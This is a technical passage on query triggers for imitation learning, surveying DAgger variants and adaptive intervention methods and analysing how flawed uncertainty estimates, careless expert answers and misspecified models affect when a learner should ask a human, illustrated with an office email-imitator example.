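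*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which uses a prediction instead of a distance. A second network predicts when the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount, and hands control to the expert in those situations. Zhang and Cho set that amount at 0.05, on a steering scale from −1 to 1, so that about 20 percent of the initial examples would count as unsafe. In a racing simulator with a rule-based program as the expert, a learner trained only on recordings drove the test tracks without failure, with the expert in control 7 percent of the time on empty roads and 11 percent in traffic. After three more rounds of training, the learner could drive perfectly without help. It handed over less of the driving each round, even though the cutoff stayed the same, because its own driving improved.

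*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) argues that a learner can match the expert's action by chance in a situation it has not learned to handle. Its learner is therefore an ensemble of networks that may act only if the networks' outputs vary little and their average is close to the expert's action. The paper compares the two conditions on a simulated running robot, with five cutoffs for each. For the same loss in the combined performance of learner and expert, the cutoff on variance produced a better learner than the cutoff on distance from the expert. Applying both conditions was more cautious than applying either alone.

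Menda and colleagues gave no method for choosing the two cutoffs. In a simpler pendulum test, they searched for values that let the learner act in a fixed share of all possible situations, but this becomes impractical when a situation has many dimensions. The second condition also needs the expert's action for comparison, so it protects the robot during training but doesn't reduce the attention required of the expert.

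#### Learning the cutoff from takeovers

Kelly and colleagues instead set the cutoff using human interventions. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the learner drive and takes the wheel when the situation looks dangerous. The system records the ensemble's doubt at each takeover and sets the cutoff to the average of the last quarter of these values, when the learner is most like its final version.

Kelly and colleagues then started the trained learner in simulation from similar positions on either side of this cutoff. It collided 12 times as often per metre and left the road 20 times as often when it started with doubt above the cutoff rather than below it. Across 40 random arrangements of obstacles, the learned cutoff was also close to the best possible for separating free road from obstacles and roadside. But they used the cutoff only to assess the trained learner, and left its use as a trigger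 to later work.

An average is probably too high a cutoff. If the recorded doubts are spread evenly around it, half of the takeovers happened at a lower level of doubt, where an imitator with this cutoff would not have asked. An office could copy the method by having the employee read every draft for a few weeks and recording the score of each one she overrules. To catch nine in ten of the drafts she would overrule, it should set c at the 10th percentile of the recorded scores, then check whether the resulting number of queries fits her budget.

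#### Different cutoffs for starting and ending help

A robot with a single cutoff keeps handing control back and forth when its difference from the human's action hovers around that cutoff. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two cutoffs to reduce this switching. The robot requests help when SafeDAgger's network predicts that its action would differ from the human's by more than the first cutoff. Once the human is in control, the robot compares its proposed action with hers and takes over again only when the actual difference is below a second, lower cutoff. The second cutoff was a tenth of the first in two of the paper's three simulated tasks and half of it in the third.

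In these simulations, with a trained program in place of the human, LazyDAgger switched control 79, 56 and 46 percent less often than SafeDAgger. In ten trials of smoothing and folding a real piece of fabric, LazyDAgger succeeded eight times and SafeDAgger twice. The two cutoffs were equal in the fabric trials, so the improvement there must have come from using a real comparison instead of a prediction to decide when to end help. Hoque and colleagues also had to tune both cutoffs by hand, starting from SafeDAgger's 20 percent and rerunning the experiment after each change, which uses up the human time the method is supposed to save.

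#### Cutoffs from a target rate

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) removed the need to tune cutoffs by hand. The supervisor states what share of steps may start a request for help, and the robot sets its cutoffs at the matching percentile of the scores from situations it has already visited. One score measures novelty (ensemble disagreement) and the other measures risk (the estimated chance of failing the task). For example, if a robot threading a ring over a peg has seen a jammed ring many times but still doesn't know how to free it, the situation has low novelty but high risk.

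With a target of 1 percent, novelty triggered a request on 1.15 percent of steps and risk on 0.79 percent. Each rate is close to the target, but they add up to 1.94 percent because each score has its own percentile cutoff. An office that set the cutoffs for two scores at the 97th percentile could likewise get up to 600 queries instead of 300.

A target for the number of requests does not limit how much work the human does. In successful training episodes on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger made only 0.88 requests per episode, but each led to a long intervention, and the human performed 42 percent of all actions, versus 18 percent with SafeDAgger. The extra work produced a better robot, which succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts after training, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Removing either of ThriftyDAgger's two scores reduced its successes to 49.

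### Learning when the expert would step in

The most direct successor to these methods is the adaptive intervention mechanism (AIM). *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) compares AIM with ThriftyDAgger and argues that variance is a poor guide to when a person would intervene. In one of the paper's driving examples, the car ahead swerves and a human would take over, but the ensemble's variance stays low. In another, the variance triggers a request on a curve that the learner has already mastered.

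AIM learns the trigger from disagreements with the expert:

1. For the first two episodes, the expert watches and takes over when the learner's action differs too much from the expert's own.
2. A network learns to give a value to each combination of situation and action. In situations that the expert handled, the target is −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the learner's current action if the two differ by more than a set tolerance.
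3. A further training term spreads high values back to the situations that lead up to a disagreement, so that the learner can ask before it makes the mistake.
4. The learner asks if the value of its intended action is above the 95th percentile of the values in situations it has handled by itself.
5. The expert stays in control until the learner's proposed action is within the tolerance again.

Tests of AIM used a driving simulator and a grid of four rooms. Each method could use at most 2,000 steps of the expert's attention.

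| | AIM | ThriftyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: success rate | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Driving: share of steps by the expert | 24% | 21% | 55% | |
| Four rooms: success rate | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Four rooms: steps by the expert | 400 | 2,000 | 2,000 | |
| Four rooms: share of steps by the expert | 9% | 27% | 36% | |

In the driving task, AIM almost matched the expert with about as much help as ThriftyDAgger received, so the gain came from asking in better places. On a simple road with a few obstacles, AIM asked only near the obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger asked along the whole stretch. In the four rooms, AIM did better than ThriftyDAgger with a fifth as many expert steps. Without the training term in step 3, AIM's success rate in the driving task fell to 0.57, no better than ThriftyDAgger's, which suggests that much of AIM's advantage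 depends on anticipating mistakes.

Falling values can't fully explain why the learner asks less as it improves, though Cai and colleagues give that as the reason. The cutoff in step 4 is a percentile of the current values, so if all of them fell equally towards −1, the same 5 percent of situations would still lie above it. The load can fall if interventions get shorter, which step 5 allows, or if the learner spends less time in the situations with the highest values. An office that wants queries to become rarer should also set a fixed minimum for the cutoff, so that the imitator doesn't ask about messages below it, even those in the top 5 percent.

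The "expert" in both tasks was a trained network, which isn't subject to fatigue or doubt about what to do. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no human participants and that human demonstrations may be faulty. The percentages also come from the best version of each learner in five training runs. For the office, the idea worth taking from AIM is to train the trigger on the drafts that the employee overruled, because disagreement with her is much closer to the error probability in the cost rule than ensemble variance is.

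### Asking only when the teacher can help

In *When and What to Teach*, the teacher that answers queries often doesn't know the right action, unlike the people and programs in the earlier examples. The student is a small language model that carries out tasks on websites, and the teacher is GPT-4o, a larger model. When the student fails, the teacher can attempt the same task, and the student then trains on the difference between the two attempts. But the teacher solved only 84 of 125 tasks in one test, MiniWoB, and 73 of 150 in another, TimeWarp. In a MiniWoB run that called the teacher after every failure, 41 of 87 calls produced nothing usable.

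The proposed gate keeps a record of the teacher's past attempts. After a new failure, it finds the most similar earlier failures and calculates how often the teacher succeeded on them, giving closer matches more weight. It calls the teacher if this estimate is at least 35 percent in MiniWoB or 30 percent in TimeWarp. It also calls the teacher if the record contains too little similar experience, so that new kinds of task are not ruled out. A cutoff of 30 percent makes sense if a usable demonstration is worth about 3.3 calls.

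In the MiniWoB run, the gate reduced wasted calls from 41 to 29. The next table shows the gate's effect with DPO and SimPO, two standard training methods that teach the student to prefer the teacher's successful attempt over its own failed one.

| | Teacher calls, no gate | Teacher calls, gate | Tasks solved, no gate | Tasks solved, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DPO | 87 | 70.5 | 37.5 | 38 |
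| MiniWoB, SimPO | 76.5 | 55.5 | 44.5 | 42 |
| TimeWarp, DPO | 105 | 82 | 41 | 39.5 |
| TimeWarp, SimPO | 97.5 | 73 | 50 | 46 |

With SimPO, the gate saved 21 calls in MiniWoB and the student solved 2.5 fewer tasks, or about eight calls saved per task lost. In TimeWarp, the gate saved about six calls per task lost. These ratios are rough because the differences in tasks solved are about as large as the variation between runs. If the differences are real, the gate is worthwhile only when a solved task is worth less than about eight calls in MiniWoB or six in TimeWarp. The full method also trains on only the most informative steps of each attempt. It averaged 22.6 percent fewer calls and 52.1 percent less training computation than the versions with neither the gate nor this selection of steps.

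*When and What to Teach* also tests the gate separately from the student's training by replaying 111 recorded TimeWarp failures, 40 of which the teacher could solve. Finding 20 of these took 45 calls to the teacher with the gate and an average of 56.6 with failures chosen in random order. Finding 35 took 84 calls with the gate and 95.9 in random order. The gate's relative advantage is smaller at 35 because both methods have by then called the teacher about most of the failures.

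The same idea changes the cost rule. If the person who answers is also wrong with some probability, a query is worthwhile only if

(imitator's probability of error − her probability of error) × cost of an error > cost of a query

With costs of 50 and 1, an imitator that is wrong 40 percent of the time shouldn't ask an employee who would be wrong 39 percent of the time. But that doesn't mean it should act. The web agent has already failed when the gate decides, so skipping the call does no further harm to that task. An office imitator decides before the letter goes out, so if neither it nor the employee is likely to be right, it should hold the letter or pass it to someone else. *Physical AI* similarly notes that, for robots, fewer interventions may reduce cost, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

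### The cost of interruptions and delay

The four minutes per query in the cost rule are mostly not spent answering. Suppose the answer takes one minute, and the employee loses three more by putting down her other work and finding her place again. *LazyDAgger* describes a supervisor's burden in the same way:

burden = (time per switch × number of switches) + time spent helping

By this formula, 300 separate queries take her 20 hours a month. If she answers them in batches of ten, they take only 6.5 hours, or 1.3 minutes each. The office still loses 200 minutes to each error, so the cost rule's threshold for asking falls from 2 percent to 0.65 percent.

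The formula also shows when longer interventions are worthwhile. In the fabric trials, LazyDAgger needed 43 human actions and 21 switches, while SafeDAgger needed 34 actions and 53 switches. LazyDAgger therefore takes less of the supervisor's time if a switch takes more than 0.28 times as long as an action. In the simulated tasks, the break-even switch times were 0, 4.3 and 7.6 times the length of an action. A supervisor who can respond instantly has less reason to avoid short interventions than one who has to walk across the room.

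Batching delays answers. With 15 queries in an eight-hour day, a query waits nearly two and a half hours on average for its batch of ten to fill. The imitator also can't learn from the first answer before asking the other nine questions, so a batch about one new kind of message wastes most of its queries. Urgent messages need to go to her directly, and the imitator should avoid putting near-identical messages in the same batch.

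Even without batching, waits grow sharply as queries take up more of her time. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and highly variable answering times, the average wait is the average answering time multiplied by r/(1 − r), where r is the share of her available time that queries take up. At four minutes per query, the average wait is 4 minutes when r is 50 percent, 36 minutes at 90 percent and more than two hours at 97 percent. Setting the budget at the most queries she can answer therefore guarantees long delays, which also violate the fairness condition described earlier.

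Some robots can't wait for an expert to respond. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes EnsembleDAgger as having the expert supply an action at every step, which reduces the delay from human decisions but requires the expert's constant attention.

The best direct evidence on interruptions is the user study in *ThriftyDAgger*. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed help.

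| Average per session | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Card pairs found | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Robot tasks completed | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Robots' mean idle time, in steps | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |

Participants found LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger less demanding and less frustrating than SafeDAgger. They also preferred both to HG-DAgger, which required them to watch all three robots continuously and left no time for the game. But the number of interruptions doesn't explain most of the results. LazyDAgger interrupted people less than half as often as SafeDAgger, yet they found only three more pairs in the game, well within the variation between participants. ThriftyDAgger interrupted them only slightly less than LazyDAgger, but they did much better at the game and the robots did much better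 at their work. ThriftyDAgger's robots probably needed less help in total because they asked at more useful moments.

### When more queries make the imitation worse

The studies of robots offer only indirect evidence of how quickly people's answers get worse as queries become more frequent. Zhang and Cho warn that constant labelling easily exhausts a human operator, and that people drive badly when the car doesn't respond to their steering. Kelly and colleagues observed that ordinary DAgger became unstable in later rounds of training, as the learner gained more control. They suspected that the human drivers felt a lag and gave worse labels, but they did not measure the labels, and their explanation concerns shared control of a vehicle, not the number of questions. The user study reports totals for whole sessions, which can't separate worse answers from less time to give them.

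The possible damage is still easy to calculate. In the month of messages above, the employee might answer 1 percent of queries carelessly when she gets 300, 3 percent when she gets 600 and 8 percent when she gets 1,200. These rates are invented for illustration. An error here is any reply that differs from what she would have chosen with enough time.

| Queries | Errors by the imitator | Careless answers | Total errors |
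|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 0 | 119 |
| 300 | 61 | 3 | 64 |
| 600 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 1,200 | 22 | 96 | 118 |

Under the simple cost rule, the imitator would make 1,200 queries, and the office would have almost as many errors as if the imitator never asked. If an error costs 50 units, the total cost is 3,500 units with either 300 or 600 queries and 7,100 with 1,200. The corrected rule, which subtracts the probability that the person answering is wrong, still leads to too many queries, because each additional query also makes her less careful with the others. When the load rises from 300 to 600 queries, her careless answers to the original 300 increase from three to nine.

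Careless answers do more harm to a Bayesian imitator, because it learns from them. The theorems of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume that the demonstrator answers queries as she would if she were handling every message. Suppose model 3 is true in the complaints example, so the employee would normally send 10 percent of these replies, but under pressure she approves every draft she sees. With α = 0.005, the imitator initially sends 10 percent of the replies by itself and asks about 80 percent. If she answered carefully, 18 percent of the replies would be sent overall. Because she approves every draft, 90 percent are sent, which is nine times her normal rate, while the theory's upper bound is 1.8 times that rate.

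In this case, asking about every complaint is worse than never asking. If the imitator always asks, the office sends every reply, and the total variation distance from her normal behaviour is 0.9. If it never asks and follows its posterior average, the distance is 0.78. The first careless "send" also removes model 3, the correct one, from the top set. After that, the imitator seldom asks about complaints, and it has learned how she behaves when overworked.

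Before raising the query budget, an office should check how well its employee handles the current one. It can show her some old messages again on both quiet and busy days, without marking them as repeats. If her error rate is 1 percent on quiet days and 8 percent on busy ones, 100 repeats shown on quiet days would produce about one error, and 100 shown on busy days about eight. The repeats add to her load, so they should replace other queries.

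The cutoff can also follow her workload. *ThriftyDAgger* suggests a lower target rate at night, when fewer operators are available, and a higher one during training than after deployment. In the office, the cutoff could be 2 percent on a quiet morning and 5 percent when the queue is long. The imitator could hold any message that could do serious damage until she has time to read it carefully.

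## When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Practical imitators have neither an exact posterior, which would give α a definite meaning, nor a good score, which would do the same for c. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* thought that most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, falls short of perfect Bayesian updating. Some of these shortfalls only change how much protection a given cutoff provides, but others remove protection that no cutoff can restore.

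### Evidence counted more than once

Suppose a client writes three times about one problem, and the employee replies each time. She made one decision, but an imitator that treats her replies as independent counts it three times. Counting evidence k times raises each model's likelihood to the power k, which makes the posterior too concentrated.

The effect is easiest to calculate with two models of equal prior weight, a correct one and a rival. Let R be the probability the rival gave all her answers so far, divided by the probability the correct model gave them. R starts at 1, and its expected value never rises. For example, if the correct model gives "send" a probability of 90 percent and the rival gives it 10 percent, a "send" divides R by 9 and a "hold" multiplies it by 9. The expected factor is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.

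The proof of the top-set theorem used Ville's inequality, which here means that the chance of R ever reaching L is at most 1/L. The same limit applies to a gambler who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt. If she had more than a 1 percent chance of ever holding 100 times her starting money, she could plan to stop at that moment and would profit on average, which is impossible with fair bets.

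The correct model leaves the top set when the odds against it exceed (1 − α)/α. With exact updating those odds are R, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever losing the correct model is at most α/(1 − α), or about α. (The general limit of α/w gives 2α here, which is slightly weaker.) If the imitator counts the evidence k times, the odds are Rᵏ. They exceed (1 − α)/α as soon as R exceeds the kth root of that number, so the limit becomes

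(α/(1 − α))^(1/k) ≈ α^(1/k)

With k = 2, an α of 10⁻⁶ protects only as well as 10⁻³ should, so the designer needs an α of 10⁻¹² to restore the original limit. With k = 10, which could happen if the employee answers a whole batch based on one judgement, an α of 10⁻⁶ protects only as well as 0.25 should.

The limit is nearly exact when each answer changes the odds only slightly. When answers change the odds a lot, as in the 90 and 10 percent example, the true chance is below the limit but grows just as fast. The table uses α = 0.01.

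| Times each answer is counted | Lead of "hold" answers that removes the correct model | Chance that this happens | Limit from Ville's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.14% | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 10% | 22% |

The loss is permanent in every row. Only the rival remains in the top set, so θ is 0 and the imitator never asks again. It sends 10 percent of the replies instead of 90 percent.

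With more than two models, the proof of the top-set theorem fails at its first step. In the complaints example with model 3 true, the expected value of the inverse weight stayed at 100 after one answer. If the imitator counts that answer twice, the inverse weight falls to 2.6 after a "hold" and rises to 7,867 after a "send", so its expected value increases to 789.

If the office knows k, it can correct for the overcounting without extra queries. For example, an imitator that counts everything twice and uses α = 10⁻¹² drops a wrong model after the same number of answers as one that counts correctly and uses α = 10⁻⁶. But k is rarely the same for every kind of case. If complaints arrive in threes and invoices arrive one at a time, an α small enough for complaints makes the imitator ask about invoices three times as often as it needs to.

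### What an ensemble leaves out

The usual substitute for a posterior is an ensemble, and the most favourable assumption about an ensemble is that its K members are independent draws from the posterior. A model with posterior weight v is then missing from all of them with probability

(1 − v)ᴷ

| Posterior weight v | Missing from 5 members | Missing from 50 members | Members needed for a 1% chance of missing it |
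|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 0.5% | 44 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 61% | 459 |
| 10⁻⁶ | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4.6 million |

A designer who sets α to 10⁻⁶ wants protection against models that only an ensemble of millions would contain. In an ensemble of five equally weighted members, each has a fifth of the combined weight, so every α below 0.2 puts all five in the top set. Lowering α from 0.1 to 10⁻¹² therefore adds no protection, though it may lead the designer to think the imitator is safer.

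An ensemble is more likely to leave out a model if its members err together. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all members are effectively copies of a single draw, perhaps because they started from the same pretrained network. Then a model with weight 0.1 is missing with a probability of at least 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percent, even if the office trains thousands of members.

In the 2021 discussion, Paul Christiano wrote that efficient algorithms are likely to run one hypothesis most of the time rather than all of them. An imitator that runs only one hypothesis can't detect disagreement, so its θ is always 0. Vanessa Kosoy expected that efficient algorithms could consider several plausible hypotheses, and suggested ways of finding them. One was to train, for each prediction, a second network that makes the opposite prediction, and compare how long the two take to train or how large their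 weights become. If the opposite prediction fits past answers almost as easily, the imitator should treat its own prediction as uncertain. This method searches directly for a hypothesis that disagrees instead of relying on a random draw to produce one, but it requires a training run for every decision.

The Laplace approximation, another common substitute, fits a bell curve around the weights of one trained network. It can supply any number of sampled models, but they are all close to that network. If the network resembles model 1, a million samples may include nothing like model 3.

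#### Measurements of shared error

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much of a language model's avoidable error an ensemble can reveal. They defined this error as the average member's loss above the minimum that any predictor must incur, and split it into two parts. One part equals the members' disagreement, and pooling their predictions removes it. The rest is error that the members share, which disagreement can't detect.

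Across 72 comparisons of public models, both disagreement and shared error shrank as models grew, but shared error shrank faster. In the Qwen family, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size lowers disagreement by 24 percent and shared error by 47 percent. If these trends held up to a trillion parameters, disagreement would account for 13 to 33 percent of the avoidable error, depending on the family, or 10 to 42 percent after allowing for uncertainty about the minimum loss. The share was much smaller in the small models trained for the study. In the largest of these, with 170 million parameters, pooling three ensemble members removed only about 4 percent of a single member's estimated avoidable loss.

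These figures come mostly from ensemble members trained separately, which few offices can afford. Members of cheaper ensembles share most of their training, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that this removes much of the disagreement. Pairs that shared the first 62.5 percent of training disagreed 25 to 38 percent as much as independent runs. Pairs that differed only in LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen network, showed a quarter to a half of that. A cutoff chosen for independent members would therefore produce far fewer queries with adapters, even though the imitator would be no more accurate.

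Even separate training runs usually use the same data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, point out that the members of an ordinary ensemble differ only in random details such as their starting weights and the order of the examples, so their disagreement doesn't measure how much the result would change if the employee had answered a different 300 messages. To test how much this matters, the researchers drew 20 separate data sets from a known curve with noise and trained ten networks on each. The full variation was larger than the estimate from an ordinary ensemble of ten. Every method they tested underestimated this variation, including ensembles whose members train on resampled data. They recommend treating any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower limit.

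### When no model on the list is correct

In practice, every model on the list only approximates the employee. As answers accumulate, the posterior tends to concentrate on the model with the lowest average KL(employee‖model) over the messages she answered. That model can get nearly all the weight even if it is a poor approximation, because Bayes' rule only compares the models with each other.

The posterior can concentrate on one model even when no model is closest to the truth. Suppose the employee sends half of all newsletters, but the imitator has only two models, which give "send" probabilities of 25 and 75 percent and so are equally wrong. Each "send" triples the odds in favour of the 75 percent model, and each "hold" triples the odds in favour of the other. With α = 0.005, the less likely model leaves the top set once one answer leads the other by five, which happens by chance after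 25 answers on average. θ then drops from 0.5 to 0, and the imitator goes on sending either a quarter or three quarters of the newsletters, depending on which model happened to be ahead.

The damage is greater when the models leave out a distinction that matters. Suppose one complaint in five mentions a lawyer. The employee never sends a reply to those complaints without further checks, and she sends 90 percent of the other replies, so she sends 72 percent overall. The imitator's models give "send" a probability of 50, 70 or 90 percent for every complaint, whether or not it mentions a lawyer. After roughly fifty answers, only the 70 percent model is left. The imitator's overall rate is then within two percentage points of hers. But with 1,000 complaints a month, it sends about 140 replies to complaints that mention a lawyer, none of which she would have sent without further checks.

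Under the remaining model, her answers seem to vary as they do for the newsletters, which she sometimes sends and sometimes holds. The trigger is designed to ignore this kind of variation, so it treats the imitator's ignorance as inconsistency on her part. Jiménez and colleagues found the same pattern in their ensemble. Where the curve was hardest to learn, the networks were clearly wrong but agreed with each other, and the estimate attributed their shared error to noise in the data, although the data had almost no noise there.

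#### What the theorems lose

If no model on the list is correct, w is zero, and the limits on querying and divergence no longer hold, nor does the top-set guarantee. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is infeasible in many contexts. They thought it plausible that if the best approximation on the list seldom causes a certain bad event, the imitator will seldom cause it either, but they left this to later research. That result would not help with the lawyers, because the best approximation in that case sends 70 percent of the replies itself.

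Part of the protection holds even if no model is correct. The minimum rule keeps the imitator from taking an action by itself too often as long as some model in the top set gives that action no more probability than the employee does. The office could add a crude model that never sends replies to complaints that mention a lawyer and sends 70 percent of the rest. This model is wrong about ordinary complaints, but it fits the employee's answers much better than the other three and would stay in the top set. The imitator would then never send one of the dangerous replies unassisted. The list of models must include the distinctions on which the worst errors depend, even if it doesn't describe the employee perfectly.

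#### Learning more slowly

The posterior may not even converge to the nearest model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example with simulated data. Half of the points lay exactly at the origin, and the other half were scattered around a flat line. The models were polynomials of degree up to 50, all assuming the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line was the nearest of these models and had substantial prior weight, but with 100 points the standard posterior favoured curves that followed the noise and predicted badly. In the main experiments, the posterior moved to ever more complex models as the data grew. Without the points at the origin, standard updating worked well. The 2017 journal version added that the usual theorems on convergence to the nearest model don't cover this case.

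The remedy, SafeBayes, raises each likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before updating. Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and at 0 the imitator never learns. SafeBayes goes through the data in order and chooses the η at which single models drawn from the posterior best predict the next observation. In the example, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well.

A learning rate η below 1 has the opposite effect to counting evidence several times, so if the imitator counts everything twice, η = 0.5 cancels the error exactly. A lower η also means more queries. In the complaints example with model 1 true and α = 0.005, the imitator needed about 80 answers over 800 complaints to drop model 2. With η = 0.4 it would need about 200 answers over 2,000 complaints.

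Slower learning also has limits. For the newsletters, η = 0.4 raises the average time to false certainty from 25 answers to 169 but doesn't prevent it. For the complaints that mention a lawyer, slower learning only delays the wrong conclusion, because no learning rate adds a model that takes the mention of a lawyer into account. SafeBayes is useful when a model on the list is good enough for the job but the posterior might not concentrate on it.

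#### Longer exchanges

Leaving the correct model out of the candidates does more harm in long exchanges. Foster and colleagues' guarantee, which was the same for 20 messages as for 200, assumed that the demonstrator's policy was among the candidates. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens without that assumption. They measured error by squared Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of two sets of probabilities. If the best candidate has an error of 0.01 relative to the employee over a whole twenty-message exchange, the standard training method can produce an imitator with an error of about 0.2, ignoring constants. The error can be even larger if some candidates give near-zero probability to things the employee does.

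In principle, a better method can keep its error within a constant factor of the best candidate's, but it requires too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that any method that adds up a separate loss for each message, including the objectives used in online imitation learning, can't guarantee an error closer to the best candidate's than a factor proportional to the length of the exchange. For one simple class of models with two actions, such as "send" and "hold", efficient algorithms can divide this factor by any constant the designer chooses. The office could instead shorten the exchanges, for example by having the employee read every fifth message.

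### Errors of level and errors of ranking

An uncertainty score can be wrong in its level or in its ranking. If every score is a tenth of what it should be, the level is wrong, and dividing the cutoff by ten restores the intended queries. A cutoff set at a percentile of the scores needs no correction in this case. If a dangerous message has a lower score than a harmless one, the ranking is wrong, and any cutoff low enough to trigger a query for the dangerous message also triggers one for the harmless message.

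The month of 10,000 messages from the previous section contained 119 expected errors, 30 of them in the 100 riskiest messages. Suppose a blind spot gives these 100 messages the lowest scores of the month, and the other scores are correct.

| Score | Errors left after 300 queries | Errors left after 1,200 queries | Queries needed to cover the 100 riskiest messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61 | 22 | 100 |
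| Everything too low by a factor of ten | 61 | 22 | 100 |
| The 100 riskiest messages ranked last | 84 | 52 | 10,000 |

With the blind spot, the imitator still makes more than twice as many errors as it would with the correct score, even with four times as many queries. If k is the same everywhere, counting evidence too often mainly makes the level of the uncertainty score wrong, whereas a model missing from the ensemble makes its ranking wrong.

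If uncertainty scores are too high or too low for only some messages, the ranking of all the messages is wrong too. For example, if scores for complaints are ten times too low and the others are right, many risky complaints rank below routine invoices. The office can repair the ranking by giving complaints their own cutoff, but it can't do this for a group it doesn't know about.

#### Ranking tasks and ranking situations

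In robotics, researchers often judge an uncertainty score by whether it is higher for tasks that the robot fails. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests calibration by comparing each task's average uncertainty at the start with the policy's success rate, and repeats the comparison with five wordings of each instruction. Keller and colleagues used the same kind of test on ten simulated household tasks, then checked whether the scores could also rank different starting positions within a task.

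Across tasks, the disagreement between two policies predicted failure well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 (1 would be perfect), but counting the training demonstrations for each task did better, at 0.82. Within a task, a failed starting position had a higher disagreement score than a successful one only 55 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The best of the Gaussian-process scores, which measure distance from the training data, reached 61 percent.

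Part of this weakness comes from the test. At that stage of training, 44 percent of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting position, which no score computed at the start can predict. Still, an office that validated its score only by kind of message could make the same mistake. It might conclude that the score works because complaints score higher than newsletters and are harder, even though the complaints it sends to the employee could be selected almost at random.

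Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested rankings and numerical accuracy separately for language models. They estimated each model's error on single words by comparing it with a stronger model, then fitted a straight line to predict that error from the uncertainty score. For the largest models of four public families, disagreement explained 27 to 54 percent of the variation in error, while the entropy of a single model's predictions, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty, explained 10 to 27 percent. Shifting or rescaling the score can't explain the remaining variation, because the fitted line already corrects for scores that are uniformly too high or too low.

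### Unfamiliar inputs

An uncertainty trigger is most valuable when the imitator meets something new, but the evidence that it works in those cases is mixed. Keller and colleagues changed a robot's starting observations in 17 ways and recorded how often a changed observation had a higher uncertainty score than an unchanged one from the same task.

| Change | Disagreement of two policies | Gaussian-process score, camera and text features | Gaussian-process score, action features |
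|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction translated into German | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 69% | 76% | 82% |
| Another object placed next to the target | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Robot's reported position wrong by 3 cm | 62% | 50% | 62% |
| Average of all 17 changes | 80% | 81% | 86% |

All three scores detected new language and missing images, but they were much worse at detecting small physical changes. One missed the position error completely, although its input included the robot's position. A separate score computed from the position data alone detected the error every time, so the thousands of other numbers in the first score's input had obscured it. This is a reason for the office to compute separate scores for the text, the recipient and the attachments, because a reply with the wrong client's file may look familiar in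 every other respect.

Unfamiliar inputs also aren't always harmful. The action-feature score detected some changes almost perfectly, but their effects ranged from lowering the success rate by less than 20 percentage points to causing complete failure. Changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well lowered success by about 40 points. Mild image noise raised one of the camera scores without affecting success.

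Ensembles can nevertheless give useful warnings of gradual change. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used them to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, in simulations of a warming climate. As the climate moved away from the training data, disagreement within the ensemble reliably signalled growing errors, while the networks' own estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became less reliable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found more disagreement when language models processed specialised material, such as chess games, music notation and formal proofs, than when they processed ordinary web text, in some cases several times as much.

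No approximation is best in every case. According to the literature review in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), a large 2019 comparison found ensembles the most reliable method on shifted data, and a 2021 study found that a Laplace approximation of a network's last layer was about as well calibrated with almost no extra computation. The review also says that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compared ordinary ensembles, dropout, and BatchEnsemble, an ensemble that needs fewer computing resources and whose members share most of their weights. But there, the method that gave the highest epistemic uncertainty on shifted data depended on the dataset: ordinary ensembles for census records, BatchEnsemble for breast cancer cases, and dropout for speech sounds. An office that switches methods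 should therefore choose its cutoff again, even if nothing else changes.

### Too many warnings

When scores are too high, the employee notices immediately because her queue fills up. The natural response is to raise the cutoff, which is correct if all scores are too high by the same factor. If only some are too high, a higher cutoff can remove the useful queries and keep the useless ones.

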